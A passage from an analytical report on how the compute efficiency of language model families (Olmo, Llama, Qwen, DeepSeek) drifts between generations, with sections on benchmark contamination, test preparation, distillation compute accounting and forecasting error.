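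| Step | Months | All ten | Six used in development | Four held out | All ten, corrected for over-training | Field at 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 1 to 0424 | 2 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| 0424 to Olmo 2 | 7 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

Ai2 improved much faster than the field in the first step. Its model's MMLU score rose from 28.3%, barely above guessing, to 54.3% with the same model size and compute. Ai2 had set out to improve MMLU in particular, and not all other abilities improved. The TriviaQA score fell from 64.1% to 58.8%.

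In the second step, the correction moves Ai2 from slightly behind the field to well ahead of it. The correction is large mainly because Olmo 2 1B was trained on about 2,700 tokens per parameter, so its low score partly reflects over-training.

Olmo 2's multiplier is higher on the held-out benchmarks than on the development benchmarks. It should be lower if Ai2 had tuned the model too closely to the development benchmarks. The difference comes almost entirely from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where the score rose from 27.7% to 67.5%. GSM8K was only partly held out, because the team used 200 of its test problems during development (and left them out of the final score) and included its training problems in the late-stage data. The other three held-out benchmarks give a multiplier of 1.6, the same as the overall average, which supports Walsh and colleagues' view that most of the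 gains carried over to tests they hadn't used.

### What the ablations credit

Because the data are public, some of these gains can be traced. About 95% of the text in Olmo 2's main pretraining stage comes from DCLM-Baseline, a set of filtered web pages that another group had published. That group's own model, DCLM 7B, averages 56.9% with the same compute as Olmo 0424. Measured along Olmo 2's curve, this is a multiplier of 1.7 over Olmo 0424, or 2.3 after correction. Switching to the DCLM data could therefore account for all of Olmo 2's uncorrected gain and more than half of the corrected one, so Ai2 seems to have improved largely by adopting data that were already public.

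The next largest contribution comes from what Ai2 calls mid-training. After the main stage, the team trained the model on a smaller mixture of filtered web pages, academic papers, question-and-answer pairs, and mathematics, much of it synthetic. It did this several times with the data in different orders and averaged the resulting models. For the 7B model, this took less than 4% of the training tokens and raised the average score from 53.0% to 62.9%. Judging by the 13B and 32B models before mid-training, reaching 62.9% with the main stage alone would have taken about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, four times what Ai2 used.

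That fourfold gain is an overestimate, though. GSM8K and DROP (a test of reading with arithmetic) account for almost two-thirds of the rise in the average. On MMLU, the same calculation gives a multiplier of only 2.4. Mid-training also lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) to zero, which improves a model whatever data it is trained on.

An experiment with 50 billion tokens separates the two effects:

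| Data in the final stage | Multiple-choice tests | MMLU | GSM8K, development problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (end of main stage) | 69.6% | 59.8% | 28.5% |
| Ordinary pretraining data | 74.0% | 61.8% | 27.0% |
| Better-filtered web data, reference texts and code | 75.2% | 63.1% | 28.5% |
| The same filtered web data with mathematics and instructions | 75.7% | 63.1% | 46.5% |

Lowering the learning rate on ordinary data produced 4.4 of the 6.1 points gained on the multiple-choice tests and 2.0 of the 3.3 gained on MMLU. It did not improve GSM8K scores, where the whole gain came from the high-quality data. So the high-quality data mostly improved mathematics, and any developer can get much of the rest of the gain by lowering the learning rate at the end of a run.

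Other changes had smaller effects on scores. In a test with a 1B model, the new tokenizer raised the average on one group of benchmarks from 59.8% to 60.6%. Doubling the peak learning rate made almost no difference. After 2 trillion tokens and a final stage on high-quality data, the two settings scored 73.8% and 73.9%.

Much of the engineering went into making training stable. Olmo 0424's training had spikes in loss and in the gradient, which determines how each training step adjusts the model's parameters. The team removed documents with long repeated sequences, changed the parameters' starting values and moved the steps that keep the model's internal numbers in a normal range. It judged these fixes by the percentage of training steps on which a value was at least seven standard deviations from its recent average. For the gradient, the new starting values cut this from 0.40% to 0.03%.

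These results can't be converted into a multiplier. The new starting values slowed learning slightly, and the team had to compensate with other settings. But the new values made larger runs possible, since the older recipe would eventually have failed at larger scales. An efficiency measure based on 7B models doesn't capture this benefit.

### Olmo 3 as a nearly matched pair

*Olmo 3* (2025) presents new 7B and 32B models and describes the 32B reasoning model as close to Qwen3 32B in performance after training on a sixth as many tokens. Since Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens, Ai2 must have used about 6 trillion, which takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for a 32B model. Olmo 2 32B, released about eight months earlier, used almost the same compute, so any difference in score between the two base models is almost entirely due to efficiency.

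*Olmo 3* also claims that the 32B base model beats every other fully open base model. If that includes Olmo 2 32B, the multiplier is above 1.1. A developer keeping pace with the field would have reached 2.1, so this lower bound doesn't show whether Ai2 kept pace. But anyone can download both models and test them with the same software to get a proper estimate.

### What full disclosure leaves uncertain

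Disclosure removes almost all uncertainty about compute. For Olmo, the only remaining uncertainty comes from rounding and the small terms that the 6ND rule omits.

The multiplier from Olmo 0424 to Olmo 2 is still uncertain, ranging from 1.1 on the development benchmarks to 3.7 on all ten benchmarks after correction. That range is slightly wider than the threefold range for Large 4's compute. An analyst of Mistral's models would face uncertainty about both the compute and the multiplier.

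The slope is the hardest part to estimate. Olmo 2's 7B, 13B and 32B models lie almost exactly on a straight line, with a slope of 0.56 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute. Extending that line downwards would have given a multiplier of 4.3 over Olmo 0424 instead of 1.6. But the line predicts 53% for the 1B model, which scored 43.7%. The slope is about twice as steep between the 1B and the 7B, and without the 1B model we would have missed this because the other three fit the line so well.

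Outsiders could reduce the remaining uncertainty about Olmo by using Ai2's published data and code to train a series of small models with each generation's recipe. They could keep the model sizes and the number of tokens per parameter the same, then compare the two generations' scaling curves. Meta made this kind of comparison privately for Muse Spark, and nobody outside the company can check it. Outsiders can't run the comparison for Mistral's models.

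## Gains that come from test preparation or from other models

A higher score may not mean a more efficient training recipe, even when outsiders know exactly how much compute the model took. The developer may have trained the model on material that resembles the test, or accidentally included the test questions in the training text. The developer may also have used text from another model, whose compute is not usually counted. Each of these raises the measured multiplier, so it matters how much of the drift in the previous sections they could explain.

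### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines developers' use of knowledge about a benchmark during training. For example, Alibaba included instruction data in Qwen's pretraining, and Meta ran many experiments scored on benchmarks to help choose Llama 3's data mixture. The researchers distinguish this from training on the test questions themselves, which is widely considered wrong.

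They collected 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them at November 2023, around when developers began to describe such practices in their reports. They then fitted this formula:

score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × new

Here r is the score from guessing, C is pretraining compute, and c is the point below which models score no better than guessing. "New" is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. With Llama 2's slope, a 7-point lead in the middle of MMLU's range is equivalent to a compute multiplier of about 2.

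The researchers then tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The difference between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the tuning, and some that had scored no better than guessing improved by more than ten points.

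To check whether the tuning settings happened to suit the older models, the researchers searched for the best learning rate for each newer model on MMLU and left the older models' settings unchanged. The newer models still led by only half a point.

The researchers also created the gap artificially by tuning only the older models. The tuned copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the real difference between old and new models. When they tuned both groups, the difference disappeared.

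Changing the format of the questions had a similar effect. In the standard versions of ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, the test software checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation, without showing it a list of options. In this format, the newer models had almost no advantage. When the researchers listed the options, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. When they removed the list from MMLU, the newer models' lead fell to less than a point. The newer models were much better at answering multiple-choice questions but didn't seem to know more.

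Test preparation probably explains part of the gain from Olmo 1 to Olmo 0424, where MMLU rose from 28% to 54% in two months with the same compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list Olmo 0424, under its original name, Olmo 1.7, among the models whose pretraining included instruction data. Llama 1 and Llama 2 both came out before the cutoff, so the small multiplier between them is less likely to reflect a change in test preparation.

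### How much progress remains

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also plotted the best scores at each level of compute before and after November 2023. Tuning shrank the area between the two curves from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. The researchers conclude that most of the apparent progress came from test preparation.

That conclusion is probably too strong for compute efficiency, because the comparison doesn't correct for over-training. Based on the sizes and token counts in their list, the median model from before November 2023 had about 155 training tokens per parameter, and the median model from 2024 had about 750. At 10^23 FLOP, the refitted Chinchilla formula implies that a model trained at the 2024 ratio needs about twice as much compute to reach the same loss as one trained at the earlier ratio. If both groups score the same at equal compute after tuning, the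 newer recipes must be about twice as efficient.

The typical newer model came out seven or eight months after the typical older one. A field improving at 3x a year would gain about 2x in that time, so the tuned scores are consistent with ordinary progress. Before tuning, the corrected MMLU multiplier would be about 4, with a factor of 2 each from test preparation and a better recipe. This split is rough because it depends on the formula, but it suggests that a large part of the measured gain, though not all of it, comes from test preparation.

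The choice of tuning data also affects the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tuned one small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning datasets. Its score on MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose a method that needs only one solved example. They use reinforcement learning to train the model first on that example and then on the test questions without their answers, rewarding it when its answer matches the majority of its own attempts. Changing the example moved the score by less than a point.

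Wang and Heckel applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had tuned for reasoning. In published results, the tuned versions beat the base model by an average of 27 points. After every model was given the same test preparation, the gap almost disappeared. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with Llama models. Much of a measured multiplier between finished models may therefore come from preparation that could quickly be given to an older base model.

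### Whether preparation is a useful ability

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this kind of preparation to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which helped the runners who had access to it, and they don't consider it cheating. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and athletes came to see it as a good way to train. The researchers want preparation to be accepted for models too, with all models prepared equally before they are compared.

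Test preparation can make a model more useful. Someone who asks a mathematics question wants a complete solution, and a model that has practised writing solutions is more likely to produce one. Choosing training data to suit particular benchmarks can also improve scores on other tests. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web pages by their similarity to benchmark training questions and keeps the closest matches. In experiments with over 500 models, the method gave a compute multiplier of 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline, the filtered web data that Ai2 used for Olmo 2, and 4.7 over unfiltered data.

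The researchers removed text that overlapped with the test questions, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the gain. Models trained on data selected for ten standard benchmarks did best on those ten but lost some breadth. When the researchers instead selected data for 39 other benchmarks, the models matched or beat the baseline on the original ten. Preparing for many different tests therefore seems to produce some general ability.

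The best amount of filtering also depended on scale. At 10^20 FLOP, keeping only the top 3% of the data was best, but at 10^23 FLOP the estimated optimum was the top 30%. If a developer used the 3% filter at every scale, its small models would benefit more than its large ones, which would flatten the compute-to-capability curve.

Test preparation should not count as pretraining efficiency, mainly because it takes so little compute to add later. The MMLU tuning data contained about 30 million tokens. Training Llama 2 7B on them three times takes about 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP, less than 0.01% of the model's pretraining compute. If an older model can catch up with that little compute, its lower score was mostly due to a lack of test preparation.

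A forecast of a model's published benchmark score should include the gain from test preparation, since the developer will probably prepare the new model at least as well as the last one. A forecast of what a developer could do with an in-house model should use comparisons of equally prepared models, because the developer can tune its model for whatever task it chooses. In either case, a developer can go from no preparation to thorough preparation only once per benchmark, so the effect shouldn't be extrapolated as a yearly rate.

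Equal preparation also makes forecasting easier. Among the older models in the test-task study, a straight line in log compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before tuning and 95% after tuning on 64,000 examples. Tuned models began to do better than guessing at 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP, down from 1.3 × 10^22 before tuning, which means much smaller models could help fit the line.

### Memorised mathematics problems

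Alibaba's large gains on MATH may reflect memorisation of the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, reproduced the rest of the problem exactly for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of the problems despite seeing only part of each one.

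A model can sometimes guess the end of a problem it hasn't seen, so the comparison with newer tests matters. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced none of the endings on AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen2.5's release, or on a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025. This is strong evidence that its training data included many of the older problems.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B reproduced 21.2% of the MATH-500 endings. It scored 49.8% on MATH in Alibaba's own tests. If it had memorised the answers to those 21.2% and no others, its score on the rest would be about 36%. That is lower than the 44.2% that Qwen2 7B scored, so the apparent improvement between the generations could disappear.

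This is an extreme case, because the model could probably have solved many of the memorised problems anyway. Qwen2's training data may also have contained these problems, and if memorisation raised both generations' scores equally, it would have little effect on the drift. Wu and colleagues didn't test Qwen2, so their results show that Qwen2.5's MATH scores are unreliable but not how much of the gain came from memorisation.

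Their reinforcement-learning experiments give another reason for caution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even when the researchers rewarded its answers at random. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, it improved reliably only with correct rewards. They conclude that reinforcement learning on MATH-500 worked partly by helping the model retrieve what it had memorised. Such retrieval could also have affected some of Wang and Heckel's results, which used the same Qwen model and partly the same test.

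Controlled experiments show that such gains can be misleading. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores stayed near zero with up to 10 copies and jumped at around 100. But when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the gain vanished at every model size.

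Even a single copy of the test set in the training data lowered the test loss below the level that the fitted curve predicts for clean data with unlimited compute. A multiplier calculated from that loss would be infinite. But the estimate comes from models with at most 344 million parameters and assumes that the fitted curve holds for any amount of compute.

Adding new text to the training run weakened the effect of contamination, which suggests that heavy over-training offers some protection. It clearly didn't protect Qwen2.5 7B, which was probably trained on up to 18 trillion tokens. Larger models gained more from a given number of copies of the test problems, and popular problems may appear on many websites.

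Schaeffer and colleagues also found an error that caused widely used testing software to mark about 30% of MATH's official solutions as wrong. They warn that some scores from before August 2025 may be incorrect, so comparing them with later scores is risky.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence that contamination had inflated frontier models' scores on AIME 2025. This is compatible with the Qwen results, which involve different models and an older test. Contamination may be serious for one benchmark and negligible for another, even in the same subject. The safest measure of drift in mathematics is therefore a test written after both generations finished training, or an old test with the numbers changed.

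### Factual recall as a check

Obscure facts are harder to prepare for than a question format. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that the recall of open models of a given size improved by only 0.13 points a month. The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, on facts such as the founding year of a little-known institution or the research area of a rarely cited computer scientist. The paper relates the accuracy of 100 models to their release date and the logarithm of their parameter count.

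A tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about 15 points. Together with the monthly gain, this means the number of parameters needed for a given level of recall fell by a factor of about 1.3 a year (95% interval 0.9 to 1.8). The densing law would imply a factor of about 11.

But this result concerns efficiency per parameter, and efficiency per FLOP could have either risen or fallen. Developers have greatly increased the number of training tokens per parameter, which the main analysis doesn't account for. If a new dense model has the same size and recall as an old one but was trained on eight times as much text, its recall per FLOP is one-eighth as high. Llama 3 8B's uncorrected multiplier of 0.2 on TriviaQA fits this pattern.

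The effect is reversed for mixture-of-experts models, whose recall correlates more closely with total parameters than with active ones (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). A developer that replaced a dense model with a mixture of experts that had the same number of active parameters but ten times as many in total might gain 15 points of recall without using more compute under the 6ND rule. Recall per FLOP would rise sharply, even though recall per parameter would be the same.

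Differences between developers also look large. Estimating size from recall alone would give Llama 3.1 70B about four times its actual parameter count, and several small Qwen models only 0.3 to 0.4 times theirs. This fits the idea that Alibaba sacrificed some general knowledge for better mathematics and code. However, the test counts refusals as failures, so a model that often refuses can score lower than its actual knowledge would justify.

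A forecast for an unreleased model should therefore treat factual recall separately. A multiplier from reasoning benchmarks would overestimate the new model's factual knowledge, and compute would predict it poorly without the number of parameters.

### Counting the teacher's compute

Unlike test preparation, distillation seems to give the student model abilities that a little practice can't provide. Most of the tuned models that Wang and Heckel tested lost their advantage once the base model had practised too, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead. DeepSeek had tuned that model on solutions written by R1, its much larger reasoning model. This is only one example, but it suggests that gains from distillation are often real.

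A full count of the compute behind a distilled model has three terms:

total = 6 × N_s × D_s + 2 × N_t × G + f × C_t

The first term is the compute used to train the student, which has N_s parameters, on D_s tokens. The second is the compute used to run the teacher, which has N_t active parameters, to process or generate G tokens. Its coefficient is 2 instead of 6 because the teacher isn't being trained. G should include any text the developer generated and then threw away. C_t is the teacher's training compute, and f is the share of it assigned to this student.

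Generating synthetic text takes little compute compared with training the teacher model. Generating G tokens with a teacher trained on D_t tokens takes G/(3 × D_t) times as much compute as training it. R1 is built on DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, so generating 10 billion tokens of solutions with R1 would take about 7.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.02% of V3's pretraining compute. A trillion tokens would take about 2%.

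If the teacher has more than three times as many active parameters as the student, generating a token with the teacher takes more compute than training the student on it. The next table gives three examples, each including all of the compute used to train the teacher (f = 1).

| Student | Student's training (FLOP) | Running the teacher | Training the teacher | Total, relative to the student's training |
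|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 24x |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.7 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 24x |
| A 14B Ministral | 1.7 × 10^23 | 9.6 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 8x |

For Maverick, the table assumes that its teacher, Behemoth, trained on 22 trillion tokens and then processed all of Maverick's training text. If Meta saved Behemoth's predictions while training it, that second step would have taken much less compute. For Qwen3, the table assumes that Qwen2.5 72B wrote 5 trillion of the 36 trillion training tokens. For Ministral, it assumes that the parent model had 24 billion parameters and trained on 8 trillion tokens, and that distillation then used 2 trillion tokens.

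Choosing f is difficult because the right value depends on the purpose. If the teacher already exists and the developer is deciding whether to make one more small model, f should be 0. It should be 1 when estimating how much compute someone would need to build the student from nothing. For a teacher with several students, dividing its compute among them is a reasonable compromise.

If Maverick performs as well as Llama 3.1 405B, its multiplier is 17 when none of Behemoth's training compute is counted toward it, 1.8 when half is counted, and 0.9 when all of it is. These figures leave out the compute used to run Behemoth. A field improving at 6x a year would have reached a multiplier of 3.5 between the two releases, and counting 23% of Behemoth's training compute is enough to lower Maverick's multiplier to that level.

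Alibaba trained eight Qwen3 models on the same data collection, using about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in total. Under the table's assumptions, generating the synthetic text and all of its teacher's training add 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing this added compute among the models in proportion to their own compute raises each total by 46%, far less than the 24-fold increase for the 1.7B model when all of it is assigned to that model.

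The effect on drift is smaller still if Alibaba also used synthetic text for Qwen2.5. Let h be the uncounted compute as a fraction of the counted compute. Then

corrected multiplier = measured multiplier × (1 + h_old) / (1 + h_new)

Hidden compute distorts measured drift mainly when a developer starts to rely on it much more. If h rose from 0 to 0.46, a measured multiplier of 1.5 would fall to 1.03, but it would fall only to 1.34 if h rose from 0.30 to 0.46.

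This calculation applies to Qwen3's base models. Alibaba distilled the smaller finished models from larger Qwen3 models during post-training. Splitting the compute of Qwen3-235B-A22B equally among six of them would add 8 × 10^23 FLOP to each, which would triple the 1.7B model's total but increase the 8B model's total by only about half.

Ministral is the clearest case for including the teacher's compute. Mistral pruned these models from a larger parent model, removing parts of the network and keeping some of the trained weights. The student therefore starts from the parent's training, much as DeepSeek-V3.2 started from V3. Under the table's assumptions, counting only the later distillation would make Ministral look about eight times as efficient as counting all of the parent's compute too. This problem usually affects a developer's largest model less, because the developer has no larger model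 to teach it.

### Distillation between companies

Outsiders can't calculate how much of a model's apparent efficiency came from a teacher model when the teacher belongs to another company that doesn't disclose its compute. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but it didn't publish that evidence. If the allegation is true, some of DeepSeek's apparent efficiency came from OpenAI's training runs. Generating the teacher's text takes little compute, and that amount doesn't show how much the student model learned from the text.

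*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* describes a test that looks for signs of a shared origin by comparing models' wrong answers about rare facts. Two models that give the same false detail are more likely to share weights or training history than two that make different mistakes. But models can also share errors because they were trained on the same web pages, some of which now contain AI-written text. The test can help outsiders identify related models, but it can't show how much compute one model saved by learning from another.

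### Compute for reinforcement learning

The pretraining count also omits reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Each token takes about 2 × N operations to write and up to 6 × N to learn from, so a reinforcement learning token can take more compute than a pretraining token. DeepSeek-V3.2's post-training used more than 10% as much compute as its pretraining, and including an amount of that size would lower a finished model's multiplier by about 9%. If a developer used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, but had used almost none for reinforcement learning in the previous generation, the multiplier between the two finished models would be half what the pretraining figures imply.

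## How well earlier generations predict the next one

Each model family has too few generations to show how reliably one predicts the next. Two studies from February 2026 use thousands of models from many developers. Both help show how large a forecaster's error could be, though neither directly measures how much a single developer's compute efficiency drifts.

### Developer effects in 809 models

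*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson at MIT, covers models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It explains their MMLU-Pro scores, corrected for guessing, with one equation:

log-odds of score = constant + slope × log10(C) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The period effect measures progress that all developers share, and the developer effect measures how much better or worse one developer does than others at the same compute. The residual is the 47% of the variation in scores that the other terms leave unexplained.

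Estimated shared progress between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025) is 7.5x. The midpoints of these periods are about 19.5 months apart, so this equals about 3.5x a year, close to the 3x suggested earlier for base models. But the progress wasn't steady. The estimated gain from the first period to the middle one is already 7.8x, which implies no shared progress over the following nine months.

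The estimate also depends on which models are included. Among the 122 models from major developers, shared progress is 2.2x, and there could easily have been none. Among the 61 larger models in that group, it is about 51x, mainly because their scores rise more slowly with compute, so the same gain in score is equivalent to a larger increase in compute.

The study gives each developer's efficiency as a multiple of small developers' efficiency. The multiple is 2.3 for DeepSeek, 4.8 for Meta, 7.0 for Qwen and about 60 for both Microsoft and Nvidia. DeepSeek's figure isn't statistically distinguishable from 1.

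Some of these differences probably come from how the study counts compute. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on synthetic text, and Nvidia made Minitron 4B by pruning a larger model. The study lists Minitron at 10^21.4 FLOP, enough for only about 100 billion training tokens, so the larger model's training isn't included. The figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, matches the 6ND rule with total parameters instead of active ones, which overstates its compute and makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it was.

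The ranking also changes with model size. In the full sample, Meta is about twice as efficient as DeepSeek, but among the larger models DeepSeek is about seven times as efficient as Meta. A developer's multiplier from its small models may therefore be a poor predictor of its flagship's multiplier.

Mertens and colleagues estimated a single effect for each developer over the whole period because they had too few models per developer to let the effect change over time. This is the main limitation for measuring drift. If Meta's efficiency doubled relative to the field between two generations, Meta's developer effect would reflect the average, and the change would appear in the residuals.

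In a test for changes in the slope, it rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.77 and then 0.80, but these increases are well within the statistical error. If the total increase of 0.16 were real, it would add 0.16 log-odds to a forecast for every tenfold increase in compute, or about 3 percentage points at a score of 75%.

### Why a 41-fold gap overstates drift

Within the major developers, models at the 90th percentile of the residuals use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If the residuals follow a bell curve on a log scale, a typical model is off by a factor of about 4.3 in either direction. On MATH Level 5, the ratio between the same percentiles is 186.

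Most of the spread in these figures probably has causes other than changes between generations. Many of the 809 models are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, with almost identical compute and very different scores. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example from the same leaderboard. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next best scored 36%. With the slope of 1.1 used earlier for that benchmark, the gap would look like a 90-fold difference in efficiency between two models with the same pretraining. The higher-scoring model's name includes "Benchmaxx", which suggests that someone tuned it for the benchmarks.

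The residuals also come from both small and large models. If the true relation is curved, fitting a single slope to all of them leaves errors at both ends, and over-training adds to these errors. Drift between generations accounts for only part of the 41-fold gap, so the gap is better treated as a generous upper limit on that drift.

The study also gives a reason for caution about forecasts far beyond the older data. Llama 2 70B scored 30.2%, and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6% with an estimated 5,000 times as much compute. Adding the expected effects of compute, shared progress and the change of developer to Llama 2's score gives a prediction of about 96% for GPT-4.5. The shortfall from that prediction is equivalent to a 44-fold loss of efficiency. An overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute, which is an outsider's guess, would explain part of the shortfall, but so would a curve that flattens at very large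 scale.

### Ceilings that hold from one quarter to the next

Zhang and colleagues estimate the score a developer could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and good post-training. They fit a ceiling that 98% of models with that much compute score below, rather than an average curve. At 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling is 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH Level 5.

They divided the leaderboard's models into four periods, the first running up to June 2024 and the other three covering successive quarters through March 2025. They fitted the ceiling on each period and checked it against the next. On four of the six benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, the science test GPQA and the reasoning test MUSR), the share of new models below the ceiling stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on the instruction-following test IFEval, more new models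 than intended scored above the ceiling fitted on the first period.

A coverage error of two points can mean that twice as many models beat the ceiling as expected, 4% instead of 2%. A ceiling set far too high would also have an error of at most two points, because no more than 100% of models can fall below it. The researchers also used a measure that penalises such a ceiling, and it too remained stable on the four benchmarks. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error on that measure was about a fifth lower for the compute-based curve than for a fixed score that ignores compute.

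The test is also easier than forecasting a new generation, because most of the periods are only three months apart and the researchers checked only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods being compared. Many of the new models were also fine-tunes of old base models. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in April 2024, was the most common base model in all four periods and accounted for 197 entries in early 2025. The results mainly show that nine more months of tuning by other people didn't raise the best scores of such models much.

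The researchers came closer to testing drift by evaluating 2,400 more models released between April 2024 and March 2026. Some of these used base models that hadn't existed when the leaderboard closed, including Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. The old ceilings still held on most benchmarks. The main exception was again MATH Level 5, where scores rose mostly among models with the most compute.

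Only 171 of the 1,346 newly tested models that the paper lists by base model were built on those three. Still, the result agrees with the measured Qwen multipliers, which were close to 1 on MMLU without an over-training correction and higher on mathematics. But a ceiling for the whole field can fail to show large changes in one developer's efficiency, because a developer that starts well below it could become several times more efficient without crossing it.

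The ceiling has been much less stable at a fixed model size. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the estimated ceiling rises from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro and from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest dates in the data. This is partly because the comparison starts earlier, but also because developers trained newer models of the same size on far more text.

For anyone worried about what a developer could do with an in-house model, the ceiling, meaning the best score reachable with a given amount of compute, may be more useful than the average. Zhang and colleagues found that base models with more compute often scored lower than ones with less, while the best tuned models improved much more consistently with compute. Base models were already close to that ceiling on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction following, where a forecast based only on base models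 would miss much of what post-training can add.

### The five families side by side

The table collects the family sections' measured multipliers between base models. A range means the result depends on the assumed slope or the pair of models compared.

| Step | Months | Benchmark | Uncorrected | Corrected for over-training | Field at 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | 5 | MMLU | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
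| Llama 2 to Llama 3 8B | 9 | MMLU | 0.8 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 to Llama 3 70B | 9 | MMLU | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen to Qwen1.5 | 5 | MMLU | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen1.5 to Qwen2 | 4 | MMLU | 1.3 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 3 | MMLU | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, dense | 7 | MMLU | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, mixture of experts | 7 | MMLU | 1.4 to 1.5 | – | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek 67B to V2 | 5 | MMLU | 2.0 to 2.7 | – | 1.6 |
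| DeepSeek V2 to V3 | 7.5 | MMLU | 1.4 to 2.3 | – | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 to V4 | 18 | Median of eight | 2.3 | – | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 to V4.1-Flash | 3 | Median of seven | 1.2 | – | 1.3 |
| Olmo 1 to Olmo 0424 | 2 | Average of ten | 2.9 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Olmo 0424 to Olmo 2 | 7 | Average of ten | 1.6 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 to Large 4 | 10 | – | Unknown | Unknown | 2.5 |

Without correction, all 14 measured multipliers lie between 0.4 and 2.9, and half are below about 1.3. Only DeepSeek V2 and Olmo 0424 clearly did better than the field. Thirteen of the 14 multipliers are within a factor of 3 of the field-wide figure, and the typical error is a factor of about 2. Assuming no change would have been slightly more accurate, with a typical error of a factor of 1.8.

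After correcting for over-training, the nine multipliers have a median of about 1.1 times the field-wide figure, so 3x a year is a reasonable central guess. The guess is still typically off by a factor of about 2, and the largest miss is a factor of 4.3, for Olmo 0424.

The best starting point for a forecast therefore depends on what the developer has disclosed. If only the compute is known and the developer has been training small models on ever more text, a multiplier near 1 has a better record on general-knowledge tests. If the parameter and token counts are also known, it is better to correct for over-training and then add 3x a year. For a flagship that is close to compute-optimal, over-training hides little of the gain, so 3x a year is also the more natural assumption. But the table offers little direct support for that, because Llama 3 70B, the flagship in it with the largest increase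 in compute, did badly by either measure.

The time between generations has been a poor predictor of the gain in compute efficiency. DeepSeek gained 2.3x in 18 months, while Ai2 gained 2.9x in two months. In several model families, the gains came with a particular change, such as DeepSeek's move to a mixture of experts, Alibaba's new data filter for Qwen2 and Ai2's adoption of better web data. Gains have usually been larger on mathematics and code than on general knowledge.

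The developers differ most in how they used their efficiency gains. Meta and Alibaba put much of theirs into smaller, over-trained models, so those gains hardly show in the uncorrected column. DeepSeek's progress from V2 to V3 is easier to see because its level of over-training barely changed. Ai2 had more room to catch up because it started far behind.

The table leaves out three larger figures because they rest on developers' own claims. The figure of 9 for Llama 4 Scout omits the teacher's compute, the figure of more than 10 for Muse Spark has no outside test, and the figure of 26 for Qwen3-Next is relative to a dense model, which has a different architecture. These figures show how far off a forecast based on the table could be when a developer changes its methods.

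### A worked forecast

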